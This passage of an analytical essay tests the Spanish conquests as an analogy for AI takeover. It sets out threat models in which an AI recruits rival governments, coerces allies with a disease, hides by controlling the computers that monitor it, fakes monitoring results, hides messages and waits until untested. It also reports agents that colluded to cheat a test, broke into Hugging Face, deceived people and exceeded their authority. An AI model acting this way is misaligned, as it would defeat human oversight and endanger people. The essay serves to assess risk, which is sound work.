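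Kokotajlo replied that, by the reader's standard, Alexander never conquered Persia either. His own test was whether people still had a "window of opportunity" to expel the invaders. By that test, a conquest could be complete a century before its worst consequences arrived. He admitted that he could be wrong if the Spaniards stayed because not enough people wanted them gone.

The Mexica lost their last realistic chance to defeat the Spaniards when Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521. The Indigenous members of the coalition that took the city could still have driven out the 900 surviving Spaniards that autumn if they had agreed to do it, but they had little reason to turn so soon on partners who had helped them win. Twenty years later, when peoples of western Mexico rose in the Mixtón War, the viceroy defeated them with a largely Indigenous army. Gibson points out that even the Mexica fought for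 Spain in such wars. The epidemic of 1545 then killed a large share of the people who might have turned against the Spaniards. Central Mexico as a whole therefore probably lost its chance to expel them in the 1540s, though anyone who thinks a general alliance against them was never realistic would date the loss to 1521.

By the same test, the date for Peru is 1537, when Manco's siege of Cuzco failed. Rowe considers Spanish control secure from 1539, when Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba and another Inca army surrendered in the south. But he places the "true end" of the conquest in the 1570s, when Toledo destroyed Vilcabamba and moved at least a million and a half people into Spanish-style towns. Andean lords offered Toledo 800,000 pesos to call off the resettlement, but he refused. In Rowe's view, the destruction of Vilcabamba and the resettlement convinced the lords that further resistance was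 hopeless. By Kokotajlo's definition, resistance had already been hopeless for more than thirty years, though the lords could not have been sure of that.

The great rebellion of 1780 is harder to fit into his definition. Its leaders, Tomás Catari and José Gabriel Túpac Amaru, at one point held the country from Cuzco to Tarija, in the south of modern Bolivia, except for a few besieged garrison cities. If they had a realistic chance of winning, the window had reopened after 240 years. Spain put down the main revolt by 1782. Even if the rebels had won, Spain had already taken tribute and forced labor from Peru for two centuries, so their victory would not have supported the claim that Spain had never conquered it.

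## Which parts of the precedent carry over to AI

The argument from the conquests depends on an AI having advantages like the Spaniards' and being able to use them in the same way. Some conditions behind the Spanish victories would hold for an AI and others would not, so each needs a separate comparison.

### Factions willing to ally

Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without Indigenous armies, whose leaders mostly joined him for their own reasons. States and companies today also have rivals, and in the interview with Patel, Shulman imagined an AI exploiting each government's fear that another would accept its offers. The Tlaxcalans similarly feared that Cortés would join Moctezuma if they turned him away.

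Rivalry could help an AI even if nobody knowingly made a deal with it. Shulman described companies months apart in progress, each tempted to take risks because a competitor would take them anyway. A government afraid of falling behind might likewise build an automated army before it knew how to keep control of it. Shulman thought a country with a lead of a year or two could hold back without falling behind.

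The earlier model of a city's choice shows how an AI could make joining more attractive. In its first example, a city should join once the coalition has more than a 50% chance of winning. Shulman imagined an AI that released a disease and protected only those who surrendered. If this raised *L*, the loss from opposing the winner, from 4 to 16, the threshold would fall to 25%. Governments could raise the threshold by agreeing to punish any state that helped a rogue AI. With *L* back at 4, increasing *C*, the punishment for joining the loser, from 6 to 18 would raise the threshold to 75%. The numbers are invented, but the model shows that defenders can influence the choice too, provided they stay strong enough to carry out the punishment.

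A LessWrong essay that compares rival AI systems to rival conquistadors suggests that an AI might keep its promises to human allies in order to earn a reputation for treating its friends well. It cites the lasting benefits the Spaniards gave their allies. Tlaxcala is a poor example of such benefits, because officials often ignored its privileges.

### How persuasive AI is now

Kokotajlo could not tell from Prescott whether the Aztecs were worse diplomats than the Spaniards. The evidence on AI's persuasiveness is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not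 tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The table gives the average change in agreement, in points, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
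| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Many later practiced against the AI that had beaten them but still trailed it by about four points.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

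In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

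An AI would therefore probably have an advantage in persuasion, at least when writing to strangers. But persuading someone to give 21 pence is very different from persuading a government to risk its independence. A government would have advisers and more time, and it might know that it was dealing with an AI. Shulman said that people resist persuasion a good deal, and he counted persuasion as only one of several tools. In Mexico, Cortés's most important allies joined him because they already had something to gain. The experiments do not show that an AI could create such interests where none existed.

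### Experience and local knowledge

The Spaniards at Cajamarca had long practice at seizing rulers. No AI has comparable experience of taking over human societies, though one could read accounts of every recorded coup. People have no experience of resisting an AI takeover either, so neither side would have the advantage in experience that the Spaniards had.

An AI would probably know far more about its targets than Cortés did, and more than Kokotajlo assumed, because current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and need no chain of interpreters. Shulman added that an AI able to hack computers could learn individual leaders' secrets and locations. Cortés needed Indigenous allies partly for their knowledge of local politics. An AI might need less help of that kind, but it would still need people or machines to act for it in the physical world.

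### Targets who know the story

Atahualpa apparently did not know what had happened to Moctezuma, but people today can learn about it at school. Students can also read in Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* that Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had allied with him. A government tempted to ally with an AI would therefore have a warning that Tlaxcala, one of those groups, did not have.

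Kokotajlo thought that such knowledge had helped Japan in the 1850s, when an American fleet under Matthew Perry arrived to force the country open. The Japanese government had followed foreign events through Dutch and Chinese visitors to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned it that Perry was coming. Kokotajlo predicted that Japan's ruler would have stayed well away from the Americans, then checked and found that he had. He did not think this knowledge was the main reason Japan kept its independence, and suggested that Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more.

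Knowing about Cortés's conquest would help only if an AI takeover looked similar. A ruler who has read about Cajamarca will avoid meeting armed strangers in a walled square, but the story won't help him much to recognize a compromised computer. Studying earlier failures by AI systems would be more useful. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, which tests advanced AI systems, wants AI companies to log cases of AI misbehavior and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. It proposed this after OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

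People can learn this way only from attempts they notice and survive, and they can learn too late, as Manco and the Mexica did.

### Reinforcements

Most of Cortés's and Pizarro's Spaniards came by ship from other colonies. An AI would have no home country to send soldiers, but it could run more copies of itself wherever it had enough computers. Starting those copies could take much less time than a voyage from Cuba.

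The precedent carries over less well to supplies, because an AI's targets own the computers it runs on. The Mexica could not attack the Cuban ports that supplied Cortés, but governments could shut down or destroy the large server farms that an advanced AI needs. Shulman called these sites identifiable and relatively vulnerable in the early stages. In his example, a single copy of an 80-terabyte model would need 500 to 1,000 of the leading chips of the time, which had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. The AI might later transfer many of its abilities to smaller models, which would be easier to hide.

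Shulman expected an AI to deal with this weakness by staying hidden. If it had secretly taken over the computers that trained and monitored it, people would see good results and keep building more, supplying the AI with reinforcements. Once discovered, it might instead threaten to release a deadly disease if anyone attacked its servers. Both plans require abilities well beyond the modest advantages in Kokotajlo's version of the argument.

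### Conquerors who needed workers

The Spaniards wanted tribute and labor, so they needed most of the population alive and most local lords in office. This gave the people they conquered some bargaining power, which the Huanca lords used in court.

Patel suggested that an AI would have no such reason to spare a population. Shulman replied that an AI would at first still need people to make chips and build robots, so killing them would slow it down. That would change if it acquired a compact set of machines that could rebuild industry without human help. It might then accept even a nuclear war, because copies of it could survive and start again. Such machines would require extremely advanced technology, since even chips now depend on huge supply chains.

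As long as an AI needed human workers, those workers could refuse to cooperate if they knew what was happening. Shulman thought the long supply chain helped mainly by giving governments a chance to regulate AI before a takeover began.

The Spaniards' need for labor affected how they ruled more than it helped them win battles. If an AI did not need human labor, a takeover would therefore not be much less likely, but the result could be far worse. There would also be less reason to expect the AI to keep its promises to its allies, since it might eventually need nothing from them.

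### Cooperation among rivals

Spanish captains fought each other but did not help local rulers expel Spain, because only the Crown could grant what they wanted. Rival AI systems might not share such an authority, though Kokotajlo expected them to coordinate well anyway. Shulman thought AI factions that were bad at coordinating might destroy each other, but that it would be hard to stop them from communicating because they could use encryption or hide messages in ordinary web pages.

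An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without permission to cheat on a test in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Agents can evidently work together in large numbers against their operators' wishes. But these agents all belonged to one company and were working on the same kind of test, so they were more like members of a single conquistador expedition than like the rivals Cortés and Narváez. The case is therefore only weak evidence about whether the AI systems of competing companies would cooperate.

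An AI might also have a motive for betrayal that the conquistadors lacked, because people would gladly reward it for exposing other AIs' plot. This incentive would last only while people controlled the rewards.

### A newcomer its targets built

People choose how to train an AI and can test copies of it in invented situations before relying on it. This has no counterpart in the conquests, where Moctezuma could count Cortés's men but had not trained them and could not examine their thoughts.

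A dangerous AI might behave well until it was sure that nobody was testing it. To catch such a system, Shulman proposed that researchers find the internal signal for its belief that a situation is real, switch that signal on artificially and see whether the AI then broke the rules. He also hoped that people could use even untrustworthy systems to improve these methods faster than the systems could plot against their users.

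The tools for inspecting an AI are software, and an AI that controlled the computers running them could make the results look reassuring. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR thought that monitoring the reasoning of the most advanced models was likely to work, because they relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. METR also reported that monitoring systems already in use had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but that their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled.

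METR also found that AI agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Cortés and Pizarro set out to gain power, so current agents also appear to differ from them in their aims.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that people will have time to correct mistakes, because they expect a long stage in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not conquer humanity. They are arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that engineers must succeed on the first try, because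 a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

Cortés went through a stage in which he was visibly dangerous but could still be beaten. The Mexica recognized the danger and drove him out in 1520, but he returned with more allies and ships. A similar stage with AI would therefore not guarantee safety. Unlike the Mexica, though, people could retrain or replace a system that misbehaved, as long as they kept control of the computers it ran on.

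### The complaint about analogy

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They say the book's main chapter on AI motives includes a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, but almost no empirical research. They think the book doesn't state its premises clearly or offer a theory that data could disprove.

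The conquests are real events that historians can check, but the step from Spaniards to AI is still an analogy. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* illustrates this kind of argument with the claim that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, which they already regulate, it may do more harm than good. Such an argument works only if the two things are sufficiently similar "in the relevant ways". For the conquests, the ways in which AI would have to resemble the Spaniards include having allies and a secure source of reinforcements.

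One sound counterexample is enough to refute the rule that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else, so the conquests can count against that rule however little Cortés resembled an AI. But a critic can still make a narrower claim, for example that people could always shut down the computers an AI needs. The conquests cannot refute that claim, because the Spaniards did not depend on anything comparable.

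Analogies are hard to avoid on either side. Barnett and colleagues use several, including comparisons to Microsoft and to a coworker whose homemade cookies could in theory be poisoned. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* warns that people often turn to such comparisons too quickly, and that which one they choose can affect policy.

Where direct tests of AI exist, as they do for persuasion, they are better evidence than the conquests. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI systems are very capable. If so, tests of current systems could not rule that behavior out, but the history of Mexico and Peru could not show that it would appear.
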